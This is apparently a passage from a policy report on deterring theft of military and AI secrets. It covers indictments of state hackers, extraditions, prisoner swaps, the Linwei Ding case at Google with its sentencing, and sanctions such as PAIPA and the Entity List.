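From 2008 to 2014, Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman with a home in Canada, helped two hackers in the Chinese military steal data on American military aircraft, including the C-17 transport plane. He told them which people and companies to target, picked out useful files from lists they sent him, and translated material. Canadian police arrested him in 2014. He agreed to go to the United States, pleaded guilty in March 2016, and was sentenced to 46 months in prison that July, while the hackers remained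 free.

Xu Yanjun, an officer in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security, sought secrets about jet engines by inviting experts to China to give talks. One of them, an engineer at GE Aviation, began cooperating with the FBI, and Xu arranged to meet him in Belgium. Belgian police arrested Xu there in April 2018. That October, he became the first Chinese intelligence officer to be extradited to the United States for trial. A jury convicted him in November 2021 of crimes including attempted economic espionage, and a year later a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

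Xu Zewei was general manager of Shanghai Powerock, a company that American prosecutors say hacked for the Chinese government. They accuse him of breaking into universities doing COVID-19 research in 2020 and of joining the Hafnium campaign against Microsoft's Exchange email servers. A grand jury indicted him in November 2023. Italian police arrested him at Milan's Malpensa airport in July 2025, according to TAG24's *Italy extradites Chinese hacker accused of spying during Covid-19 pandemic to US*. Italy extradited him in April 2026, and he appeared in court in Houston on nine counts, as iTnews reports in *Alleged 'Hafnium' hacker-for-hire extradited to the United States*. The most serious charges carry up to 20 years in prison. No verdict appears to be public, and his co-defendant, Zhang Yu, was still at large when Xu arrived in the United States.

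Peter Williams, an Australian, lived in Washington, so the United States did not need to extradite him. He ran Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the United States and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploits or parts of exploits and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) notes that the broker claims to resell exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government.

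Prosecutors asked for a nine-year sentence for Williams. His lawyer argued for less on the grounds that the exploits were commercial products rather than classified government tools, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit the amount he had received, about $1.3 million. Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026) puts his employer's estimated loss at $35 million.

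### How often charges lead to arrest

*Persistent Enforcement* counted 93 foreigners in 24 cases from 2014 to early 2019 and found that police had arrested 6 per cent, or about six people. The Record counted another 22 hackers charged in 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) lists many later cases, and Justice Department announcements and press reports supply others. Together they give this rough count:

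| Period in which the charges became public | People charged | People arrested |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to early 2019 | 93 | About 6 |
| 2020 | 22 | 0 |
| 2021 to 2022 | 12 | 0 |
| 2024 to October 2026 | 23 | 3 |
| Total | 150 | About 9 |

The three people recently arrested are Xu Zewei; Amir Barati, an alleged Iranian state hacker; and a Ukrainian woman accused of working with a Russian-backed group. Montenegro extradited Barati in autumn 2026. *In Rare Move, Alleged Iranian State Hacker Extradited to US* (Arghire, 2026) describes the extradition as unusual. The count excludes Xu Yanjun, whose case was about recruiting people, and Williams, who sold exploits but was not a foreign state's hacker.

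About nine arrests among 150 people is a rate of 6 per cent. The total is approximate, because it misses some cases and includes a few people whom prosecutors charged more than once. The rate also has several biases:

- **Sealed charges are missing.** If another 50 people face charges that are still secret, the rate falls to 9 in 200, or 4.5 per cent.
- **Some of those charged may never travel.** If only 30 of the 150 ever visited a country willing to arrest them, the rate among travellers was 30 per cent.
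- **Arrests take time.** Police arrested Xu Zewei about five years after some of his alleged crimes, so they may still catch some of the people whom prosecutors charged recently.
- **Officers and civilians face different risks.** The people whose arrests *Persistent Enforcement* lists by name appear to be businessmen, freelancers or members of outside groups. The rate for serving officers is probably much lower than 6 per cent.

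A thief's risk of arrest also depends on the chance of being charged. Machtiger compares a database of 155 suspected state operations that affected American targets from 2005 to 2020 with only 15 indictments. Some indictments covered several operations, but most operations evidently led to no public charges. Suppose prosecutors charge a quarter of the hackers who work on such operations and police arrest 6 per cent of those charged. A hacker's chance of arrest is then 0.25 × 0.06 = 1.5 per cent.

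### Whether charges make recruitment harder

Some hackers appear to change their behaviour after prosecutors name them. In CyberScoop's *Accused Chinese hackers abandon techniques after U.S. indictments*, the co-founder of a security firm says that Chinese soldiers named in indictments stopped carrying out the same kinds of hacks, and that digital infrastructure linked to hackers charged in 2014, 2017 and 2018 became essentially inactive. This shows that charges can make hackers abandon their tools and servers, but those hackers may have rebuilt them elsewhere, and their employers could have replaced any who stopped hacking.

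Charges might also discourage people who have not yet been named. *Facing the Faceless Adversaries* (Nguyen, 2022) argues that even indictments with little chance of a trial deter cyberattacks, through informal sanctions and their effect on people who seek status. A talented programmer who hopes to work abroad has good reason to refuse a job that could put them on an FBI wanted poster.

But indictments haven't stopped recruitment. In 2021 the Justice Department charged three Chinese state security officers and a hacker over a front company in Hainan, which it said had since disbanded. A later Financial Times article, *Chinese hackers kept up hiring drive despite FBI indictment*, reports that recruitment continued. In it, Alperovitch, who co-founded CrowdStrike, says that Chinese contractors fear indictment more than state security officials do. This makes sense because a contractor can usually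 turn down a job, while an officer may have to follow orders and may not expect to travel freely anyway.

Governments may also get used to indictments. *Persistent Enforcement* mentions an experiment in which Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness increased, apparently because parents saw the fine as the price of extra time rather than a penalty. Similarly, an agency that expects an indictment every few years may come to treat it as a routine consequence of its operations. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, reportedly described the 2014 charges as "speaking loudly and carrying a small stick".

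Both views could be right, because some individuals may avoid hacking work while the agency finds other people to do it. Even if contractors demand more pay, the agency can probably afford it. Suppose contractors' pay made up half the cost of the $20 million operation in the first section's example, and fear of arrest raised that pay by 20 per cent. The agency would spend an extra $2 million on a theft from which it expected to gain $300 million. Criminal charges would matter much more if the operation depended on one rare specialist who would refuse the work at any salary.

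### Prisoner exchanges

According to news reports, Xu Yanjun returned to China in November 2024 in an exchange that freed the Americans Mark Swidan, Kai Li and John Leung. Xu had spent about six and a half years in custody, a third of his sentence. The United States also released Ji Chaoqun, who had gone to prison for gathering information on American engineers and scientists for Xu's intelligence service.

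States have long recovered their spies this way. Machtiger describes a Soviet intelligence operative who was convicted in an American court in 1939 and sent home in 1941 at the State Department's request. In 2010 the United States exchanged ten Russian agents less than two weeks after arresting them. It has also released hackers. It pardoned Nima Golestaneh, an Iranian hacker, during the thaw that followed the 2015 nuclear deal, and in August 2024 it returned Roman Seleznev, a Russian cybercriminal serving 27 years, as part of a much larger exchange.

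The possibility of a prisoner exchange makes a long sentence less frightening. If an officer thinks there is an even chance of going home after seven years of a 20-year sentence, the expected time in prison is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 20 = 13.5 years, which is still a terrible prospect. A contractor whose government denies knowing him may not expect to be exchanged at all. Loyal officers have more reason to expect it, because their service wants its other officers to believe that it will bring them home.

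The government pays for an exchange by giving up prisoners it holds. It also can't get back the operations that the arrest exposed.

### Retaliatory detention of foreigners

A government can detain foreigners to press for the return of an arrested citizen. In August 2014, about five weeks after Canada arrested Su Bin, China detained Kevin and Julia Garratt, a Canadian couple who ran a café near the North Korean border. China later accused Kevin Garratt of spying and held him for about two years. Su stopped fighting extradition in early 2016, which removed Canada from the dispute, and China deported Garratt that September.

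The pattern was clearer after Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, in December 2018. The United States had accused her of fraud, not hacking. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, and held them for more than 1,000 days. It released them in September 2021, on the day Meng settled with American prosecutors and flew home. China denied detaining them in retaliation.

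In both cases Canada suffered for helping the United States. If such detentions make other governments less willing to arrest suspects, they reduce the risk to hackers who travel. They haven't stopped all cooperation, since Italy handed over Xu Zewei in 2026. But a small country with many citizens or companies in China could reasonably decide that helping with one extradition isn't worth the danger to them.

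Governments have other ways to retaliate. Russia imposed sanctions on American justice officials involved in capturing Seleznev in the Maldives. In April 2025, police in Harbin, China, offered rewards for information about three people they called agents of the US National Security Agency. American hackers may therefore face some of the travel restrictions that American prosecutors impose on others.

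### Why brokers and contractors are more exposed

Military hackers can spend their whole careers at home, and the army can forbid them to travel abroad. Contractors and brokers are more likely to have foreign customers, bank accounts, houses and holidays. In 2017 the FBI arrested Yu Pingan, a malware supplier from Shanghai, when he landed in Los Angeles. In a 2020 case against five Chinese hackers, police in Malaysia arrested two local businessmen accused of profiting with them, while the hackers remained free (PBS, *U.S. charges 5 Chinese citizens in global hacking campaign*, 2020).

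Contractors are also freer to decide whether a job is worth the risk. I-Soon sometimes followed government orders and sometimes chose its own targets and tried to sell the results. It charged Chinese agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, according to Axios' *U.S. indicts Chinese hackers in sweeping cyber espionage case* (2025). A contractor who wants to spend such fees abroad may be put off by a small chance of several years in prison. After Xu Zewei's extradition, an FBI official warned that other contractors working for the Chinese government "face the same risk".

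A broker's supplier can be easier to catch than the broker. Williams lived under American law and owned a house, watches and jewellery that the court could take. Investigators identified his buyer as Sergey Zelenyuk, according to Local 10's *Senior executive for Florida-based defense contractor sentenced in espionage case* (2026). The Treasury sanctioned Zelenyuk's brokerage, but he does not appear to have been arrested. The case may therefore deter people in Western companies from selling exploits to Russia more than it deters Russians from buying them.

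Officers who run human sources cannot always stay safely at home, because meeting a source in the source's own country or a third country can be the best way to win trust and copy files. Xu Yanjun went to Belgium for this reason. Officers posted to an embassy usually have diplomatic immunity, so the host country can expel them but not put them on trial. Officers who travel without immunity, as Xu did, risk prison.

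An intelligence agency could steal a developer's model weights with little risk of arrest if it used its own officers, worked only over networks and kept everyone inside its own country. But it might then have to do without a skilled contractor who insists on travelling or a source who will only talk in person.

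## Criminal penalties for employees who take AI secrets

Unlike a hacker abroad, an engineer at an American AI developer is usually easy to arrest. But a conviction may bring a sentence much shorter than the legal maximum. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets, on 14 counts that together carried up to 175 years in prison. The judge later threw out half the counts and sentenced him to just under one year.

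### The two offences

American prosecutors can charge an employee who takes secret files with theft of trade secrets, economic espionage, or both. For either crime, they must prove that the information was a trade secret, meaning that its owner took reasonable steps to protect it and that it was valuable because others did not know it. They must also prove that the employee knowingly took it without permission. The two crimes differ in what the employee must have known or intended. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* is the source for the maximum penalties below.

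| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| What the employee must have known or intended | That the theft would injure the owner and bring someone else an economic benefit | That the theft would benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or its agent |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine per count | $250,000 | $5 million |

Prosecutors could struggle to convict someone who stole from a developer with poor security, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. In Ding's case, prosecutors described Google's guards, badge readers, login checks and limits on who could open sensitive files.

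A person can commit economic espionage without working for a foreign government. In 2025 Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the economic espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused and ruled that the law required no such involvement, Courthouse News reported. He also held that no government had to receive the secrets, according to PYMNTS, and that "benefit" could include a reputational or strategic advantage. But he already doubted the prosecutors' theory of Ding's motives, calling it "dubious" that Ding had been trying to benefit China rather than himself, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

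### How Ding took the files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began taking confidential material on 21 May 2022. He copied text from internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Google logged file transfers, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection. He continued until May 2023. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages.

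The trade secrets concerned Google's specialised AI chips, the hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They could have helped a company build the computing system needed to train an AI model, but would not have given it a finished model to run.

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company developing software to speed up AI training, began emailing Ding about a job. Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent five months in China from October 2022 and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By May 2023 he had also founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing AI data centres. That November he circulated a Zhisuan document that advertised experience with Google's platform and included the line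 "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

Google noticed a problem in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files during another trip to China. He told an investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and then resigned.

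On 29 December Google learned that Ding had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. It searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after they began. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

The search could have damaged the prosecution's case. Eighteen officers and agents arrived at about six on a Saturday morning and questioned Ding, violating his right to a warning before interrogation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California excluded his statements in its *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* but allowed the evidence from his devices, because he had voluntarily given the officers his passwords. The case therefore depended on files and records, which an employer can preserve better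 than an intelligence agency can preserve a human source.

At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that prosecutors had no evidence that he intended to use the documents for his company or for China. The jury deliberated for three hours before convicting him on all seven counts of each crime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

### Why the espionage convictions failed

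On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage but left the theft convictions in place. The main problem was that Ding had committed the charged thefts between May 2022 and April 2023, while the evidence linking his plans to the Chinese government came from September to December 2023. In November, for example, he circulated a presentation that cited Chinese policies on AI. In December he prepared an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, saying that his product would help China match international computing capabilities. Chhabria did not think a reasonable juror could infer from this later evidence what Ding had intended when he committed the thefts.

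Prosecutors replied that Ding could have planned to work with Chinese government bodies from the start. They also pointed out that he had downloaded the stolen files to his laptop in December 2023, when his interest in government customers was clear. But Chhabria thought that Ding had completed the theft by April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury that the December download was also a theft.

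Even the later evidence was weak. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. By late 2023 he had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Selling to a government may well benefit it, but a vague hope of doing so is poor evidence of what Ding wanted when he copied the files.

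Ding's incompetence may have helped his defence. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, Adams and Brown (2026), two practising lawyers, argue that timing and a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the conduct as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A thief who agreed a price with a Chinese ministry before stealing anything would leave better evidence of espionage than one who took everything he could and looked for a use later.

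The ruling therefore lowers an opportunistic thief's expected penalty. Suppose an engineer faces a 30 per cent chance of conviction, with a sentence of 12 months for theft alone or 48 months if the conviction includes economic espionage. If half of convictions include espionage, the expected time in prison is 0.3 × (0.5 × 48 + 0.5 × 12) = 9 months. If only a tenth do, it falls to 0.3 × (0.1 × 48 + 0.9 × 12) ≈ 4.7 months.

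The effect on later cases could be smaller. Ding's lawyer said that prosecutors could have solved the timing problem "with a few sentences" to the jury about what Ding intended when he downloaded the files. Prosecutors will presumably address this in future cases. They have also appealed, which they can do because an appeals court could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial.

Economic espionage cases can fail even when the accused is a state-owned company. In July 2026 the Justice Department abandoned charges against China's Pangang Group and three subsidiaries after 15 years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The department cannot bring the same charges again.

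### How judges choose a sentence

Federal judges start from a sentencing range recommended by guidelines, but they may go above or below it. For theft, the range depends heavily on the financial loss. A first offender whose theft caused little or no loss usually faces zero to six months in prison, while a loss of several million dollars can raise the range to more than four years. Intending to benefit a foreign government also raises the range.

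The loss from a stolen AI secret is hard to measure because the developer may never learn what the thief did with it. A court can instead use the cost of developing the secret, which could be enormous for a leading model or its data centres. The choice of method might therefore change the recommended sentence from months to many years, and an engineer considering theft would struggle to predict that sentence.

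In Ding's case the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc* reports that prosecutors asked for 70 months and stressed the need to deter others in Silicon Valley. His lawyers wanted three months of home confinement and argued that the publicity and his other losses would be enough to deter people. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Chhabria found a sentence without prison "hard to swallow", partly because of deterrence.

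On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The Associated Press rounded this to 12 months. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 and spend two years under supervision after his release. Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Mint reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, so the final penalty could still rise or fall.

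Other engineers have received longer sentences. Anthony Levandowski, who left Google's self-driving car project and became an Uber executive, pleaded guilty in 2020 to one of 33 trade-secret counts. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison, fined $95,000 and ordered to pay about $756,000 in restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before his prison term began. Chenguang Gong transferred more than 3,600 files from a Californian company and pleaded guilty to one count, according to the Justice Department.

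| Person | Secrets taken | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Google's AI computing systems | One year minus one day |
| Anthony Levandowski | Google's self-driving cars | 18 months, then pardoned |
| Chenguang Gong | Sensors for detecting missiles | 46 months |
| Peter Williams | Exploits for government hackers | 87 months |

Ding received the shortest of the four sentences, although he was the only one who did not plead guilty, and a guilty plea often earns a lighter sentence. The two longest sentences came in cases involving military technology and hacking tools, whose danger is easy to explain in court, but four cases are too few to establish a pattern. Judges might treat the theft of a leading model's weights similarly if they came to see the weights as weapons. Punishment is also uncertain because a well-connected offender may escape it altogether through a pardon, as Levandowski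 did.

### Chip secrets in Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea have special laws for technologies they consider vital to national security, including advanced chipmaking. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former employees of the chipmaker TSMC with taking secrets about its most advanced manufacturing process. The prosecutors asked for up to 14 years in prison for one of them, who had moved to the Japanese equipment supplier Tokyo Electron. Taiwan's law covers people who take designated technologies for use abroad, even in friendly countries such as Japan.

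In February 2025 a trial court in Seoul sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years for passing memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese competitor. South Korea's law focuses on whether the technology will be used abroad.

Under laws like these, prosecutors would not have had to prove that Ding wanted to help the Chinese government, so his plan to build a data-centre business in China would have been much more useful as evidence. But a job change between two friendly countries can also count as a threat to national security under such laws, and engineers who have done nothing wrong may worry about moving abroad.

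### Lost careers and immigration status

Ding's lawyers said that he would "never again hold a position of trust at a technology company" and that Zhisuan was defunct. They had an interest in making his losses sound severe, but an AI developer would take a large risk by hiring someone with seven convictions for stealing secrets. However, Levandowski went on running a self-driving technology company, and a founder with investors may not need an employer's trust.

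A company can dismiss an employee without a trial, and the dismissal can end the employee's career. Employers can also sue, as Elon Musk's xAI has done.

Suppose an employer has a 40 per cent chance of catching an engineer who steals its AI secrets, and a quarter of those caught go to prison for a year. The expected prison time is 0.4 × 0.25 × 12 = 1.2 months. If dismissal for theft costs the engineer five years' pay, the expected loss is 0.4 × 5 = 2 years' pay. On these invented figures, most engineers would have more reason to fear losing their career than going to prison.

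Foreign engineers who are convicted can also be deported. Ding came to the United States in 2010 and became a permanent resident in 2021, but he could now be forced to leave. He was the main carer for his eight-year-old son, who might have to follow him or grow up apart from him. Under immigration law, a theft offence with a sentence of at least one year is an "aggravated felony", which removes most defences against deportation. Chhabria may have taken a day off the sentence for this reason, though that does not guarantee that Ding can stay.

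How much all these losses matter depends on what the engineer wants. Someone who hopes to spend decades at American AI developers has a lot to lose. Someone who has already founded a company in Shanghai and plans to move there may not care much about an American work permit, and would be almost impossible to arrest after moving. Ding might have escaped prison if Google had learned of his Beijing pitch two weeks later than it did.

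### Whether certainty deters engineers more than severity

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on deterrence in 2013 and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment does. Putting more police in high-crime areas can reduce crime there, while lengthening already long prison terms seems to have little effect. This fits the common belief that Becker reported decades earlier.

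Most of this research concerns street crime, and engineers might behave differently. They probably plan further ahead than someone who robs a shop on impulse, so the difference between one year in prison and six may matter more to them. They also have better jobs to lose, and they lose them when their employer catches them, whatever sentence follows, so the certainty of being caught is especially important. No public study appears to have tested either effect on engineers at AI developers.

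Ding's behaviour is at least consistent with the research. Each upload that went unnoticed gave him more reason to think that the next would be safe. The same trick kept getting past Google's monitoring, so his chances of being caught on each upload were not independent. If each upload had an independent 2 per cent chance of triggering an investigation, an employee who uploaded files on 100 occasions would have an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of triggering at least one. But an employee who finds a reliable way around the monitoring can take 1,000 files at little more risk than ten.

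Developers can make thieves more certain of being caught without going to court, for instance by monitoring text copied into note-taking applications as well as files sent elsewhere. This monitoring deters employees only if they know that it works. Prosecutions like Ding's help to publicize the risk, but a colleague's dismissal within days of copying files might deter employees more than a conviction four years after the first upload.

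### The China Initiative

In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to investigate Chinese economic espionage. Prosecutors also charged academics with hiding links to China. At least 16 academic scientists were among those arrested, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. Critics considered the programme prosecutorial overreach with "clear racial undertones".

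Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, became one of their main examples. Prosecutors accused him of fraud, saying he hid work with a Chinese university while he received American research money. Tennessee cut ties with him soon after the charges. His first trial ended in June 2021 with a divided jury. The government planned to try him again, but in September a judge acquitted him on every charge, after he had already suffered much of the career damage that is supposed to deter thieves. LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021) reproduces the judge's order.

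Harming innocent people is unjust, and it also weakens deterrence, because people are deterred by how much riskier it is to steal than not to steal. If a thief has a 10 per cent chance of a ruined career and an innocent colleague from China has a 4 per cent chance, staying honest reduces the colleague's risk by only six percentage points. The colleague may decide to leave the country, taking years of experience with them.

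Hu's case concerned disclosure rules and research money, so its failure is weak evidence about prosecutions of people who copy a company's files. This is a better defense of tough enforcement than the scale of the problem, which its defenders point to. According to Sean Tseng, a writer for The Epoch Times, FBI director Christopher Wray said in 2020 that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours. That rate shows how much the FBI was investigating, but not how many of the suspects were guilty.

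The Biden administration ended the China Initiative in 2022 and said it would pursue Chinese economic espionage in other ways. According to The Wire China, Ding's alleged theft of critical technology was the kind of case the Justice Department wanted to focus on. But Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360. They had earlier charged Levandowski, who took Google's secrets to an American company, so they do sometimes prosecute such thefts without a link to China. Chhabria nevertheless upheld all of Ding's convictions for theft.

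## Sanctions and trade restrictions on firms that profit from theft

In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, and four Chinese entities that it linked to the company's funding. Ding's prison sentence had not penalized the company's backers. The US government has several such tools, which differ in what they deprive a firm of and how much evidence they require.

### What each tool takes away

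| Tool | What a firm can lose | What officials must establish | What the tool does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIPA | Property in the United States, loans, dollar payments, American investors | The firm took part in or benefited from a serious theft, and knew or should have known | Imports of the firm's goods |
| Treasury cyber sanctions | Property in the United States and dealings with Americans | The firm took part in serious hacking, or used secrets that hackers stole | Business that never touches the United States |
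| Entity List | American chips, software and other technology | Reasonable cause to believe that the firm threatens US security or foreign policy | Banking, and sales to American customers |
| Section 337 import ban | American buyers for a product | The product depends on a stolen secret | Sales in other countries |
| Section 301 tariffs | Part of its price advantage in the United States | A foreign government's practices are unfair | Theft by firms that export little to the United States |

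PAIPA covers thieves, those who benefit from a theft, those who gave it significant support, the entities that any of them own or control, and the chief executives and directors of the firms involved, according to the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site. A thief or beneficiary must have acted "knowingly", but this includes cases in which a person should have known, so a company can't protect itself by not asking where a new employee's files came from. The theft must have happened on or after 5 January 2023 and must pose a significant threat to US security, foreign policy or the US economy.

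The President must impose at least five of 12 penalties on any foreign firm he identifies in a yearly report to Congress, but he decides whom to identify and can waive the penalties in the national interest. No one was penalized under the law in its first three years.

PAIPA also expires in January 2030. The thefts Ding was charged with ended in April 2023, and the sanctions on his company came about three and a half years later. At that pace, a company that received stolen secrets after July 2026 would escape sanctions under PAIPA unless Congress renewed the law.

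The Treasury's cyber sanctions are based on the order that Obama signed in 2015 and kept in reserve after the pledge. The sanctions hurt firms mainly by limiting their access to banks. International payments in dollars usually pass through American banks, so a foreign bank that wants to keep its own access to dollars has good reason to drop a sanctioned customer.

The Entity List restricts a firm's access to suppliers, because officials normally presume that they will refuse a licence to sell to a listed firm. Since the most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, some entries carry an extra note, Footnote 4, which extends the restrictions to more foreign goods made with American technology. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that an entry without the note would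 do essentially nothing to stop a firm from buying Nvidia's AI processors. According to the article, however, another rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and the presumption of refusal gives the listing a practical effect.

PAIPA cannot block imports of goods, so a victim that wants to keep a competitor's product out of the country has to bring a case at the US International Trade Commission under Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930. The commission can order customs officers to stop the product at the border. A case usually takes 16 to 18 months, according to the National Law Review. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld an import ban on Chinese railway wheels made with an American company's secret process, even though the theft had taken place in China.

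An import ban works much better against railway wheels than against AI models. In 2015 the same court ruled that the commission's power covers material things, not data sent electronically. The commission might therefore be able to exclude a robot that runs on stolen weights, but not a model that Americans download or use over the internet.

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows tariffs in response to a foreign government's unfair practices, and the Trump administration used it against Chinese goods in 2018. These tariffs fall on honest exporters as well as thieves. If they cost each of 1,000 exporters $5 million, an exporter that can gain $2 million from a stolen secret loses the $5 million either way, so it is still $2 million better off using the secret than not using it. Only the government, which sees the whole $5 billion loss, has a reason to stop the theft. Tariffs might work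 if the government controls the thieves, as Xi controlled his army's hackers, but they are unlikely to deter a private company that acts on its own.

### Fujian Jinhua

The best-known example of the Entity List's effect on a firm accused of theft is Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned maker of memory chips. The American chipmaker Micron sued Jinhua in 2017, accusing it of stealing chip designs with the help of UMC, a Taiwanese partner. In October 2018 the Commerce Department put Jinhua on the list, and days later the Justice Department announced criminal charges.

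The listing did damage to Jinhua that few criminal sentences could have done so quickly. The company had built a factory but barely begun production, and it depended on American manufacturing equipment. After the listing, American suppliers withdrew their engineers and UMC suspended its work on the project. In January 2019, the press reported that production would stop that March.

On 27 February 2024, Judge Maxine Chesney found Jinhua not guilty after a non-jury trial. She concluded that prosecutors had failed to prove it misappropriated Micron's data. South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges* notes that the verdict came more than five years after the listing. Micron and Jinhua had by then settled their own dispute and dropped all litigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker defeats US DOJ espionage charges*.

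It isn't clear that the listing was a mistake. The Commerce Department's stated reason, as quoted by Global Times, was "a significant risk of becoming involved in activities" contrary to American national security, and it did not claim to have proved a theft. A judge can find the evidence of theft too weak for a conviction without contradicting that. UMC had also pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020, so the acquittal did not mean that nobody had taken Micron's secrets. But the listing came before any court had examined the evidence against Jinhua, and the acquittal could not restore the company's lost years of production.

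The low standard of proof makes the Entity List fast but also makes wrongful listings more likely. Firms that benefit from stolen technology can also go unlisted. The Seoul court that imprisoned a former Samsung manager in 2025 found that he had passed memory-chip technology to CXMT, one of Jinhua's Chinese competitors. The Standard's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reports that an American interagency committee had approved CXMT for the Entity List in 2025, but officials had not listed it by June 2026. CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and it made a net profit of about $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

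Jinhua lost its business and was later acquitted, while CXMT prospered after receiving technology that a court found was stolen. The court's finding concerned a Korean company's secrets, which PAIPA does not protect, and CXMT's profits owe much to high memory prices and its own investment. Even so, a Chinese executive who compared the two companies would have trouble seeing how the American penalty depended on theft.

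The Entity List would probably also hurt an AI developer more slowly than it hurt Jinhua. A new chip factory can't open without its suppliers' machines and engineers. An AI developer that already owns its processors can keep running them for years, so the listing would hurt it mainly when it needed more.

A listed firm may also be able to continue operating under another name. After the United States restricted the Chinese server maker Sugon in 2019, its leaders formed a new company, Nettrix, which used Sugon's technology and served the same customers. TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms* reports that the United States added Nettrix to the list in March 2025, almost six years later. An AI developer could do this more easily because its most valuable assets are files and staff.

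### The first uses of PAIPA

The State Department first used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA) on 24 February 2026, the day a judge sentenced Peter Williams for selling his employer's exploits. It sanctioned Operation Zero, the Russian broker that had bought them, along with the broker's owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. The Treasury also sanctioned all three, plus four other people and companies (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026).

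The sanctions on the affiliate mattered because a Russian broker has little business in the United States to lose. American sanctions had already restricted Russian bank accounts, and the State Department thought Zelenyuk had set up the affiliate partly to get around those restrictions while selling in Asia and the Middle East. If banks in the Emirates now refuse the affiliate's business, Operation Zero loses a way of being paid, though it can still sell to the Russian government in roubles.

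The second round, on 19 October, targeted Zhisuan, the startup incubator MiraclePlus and three entities linked to the incubator. The State Department said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital in return for a stake, according to the Associated Press. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan. It said it had received no warning and hoped to have the sanctions lifted through "candid communication", The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports.

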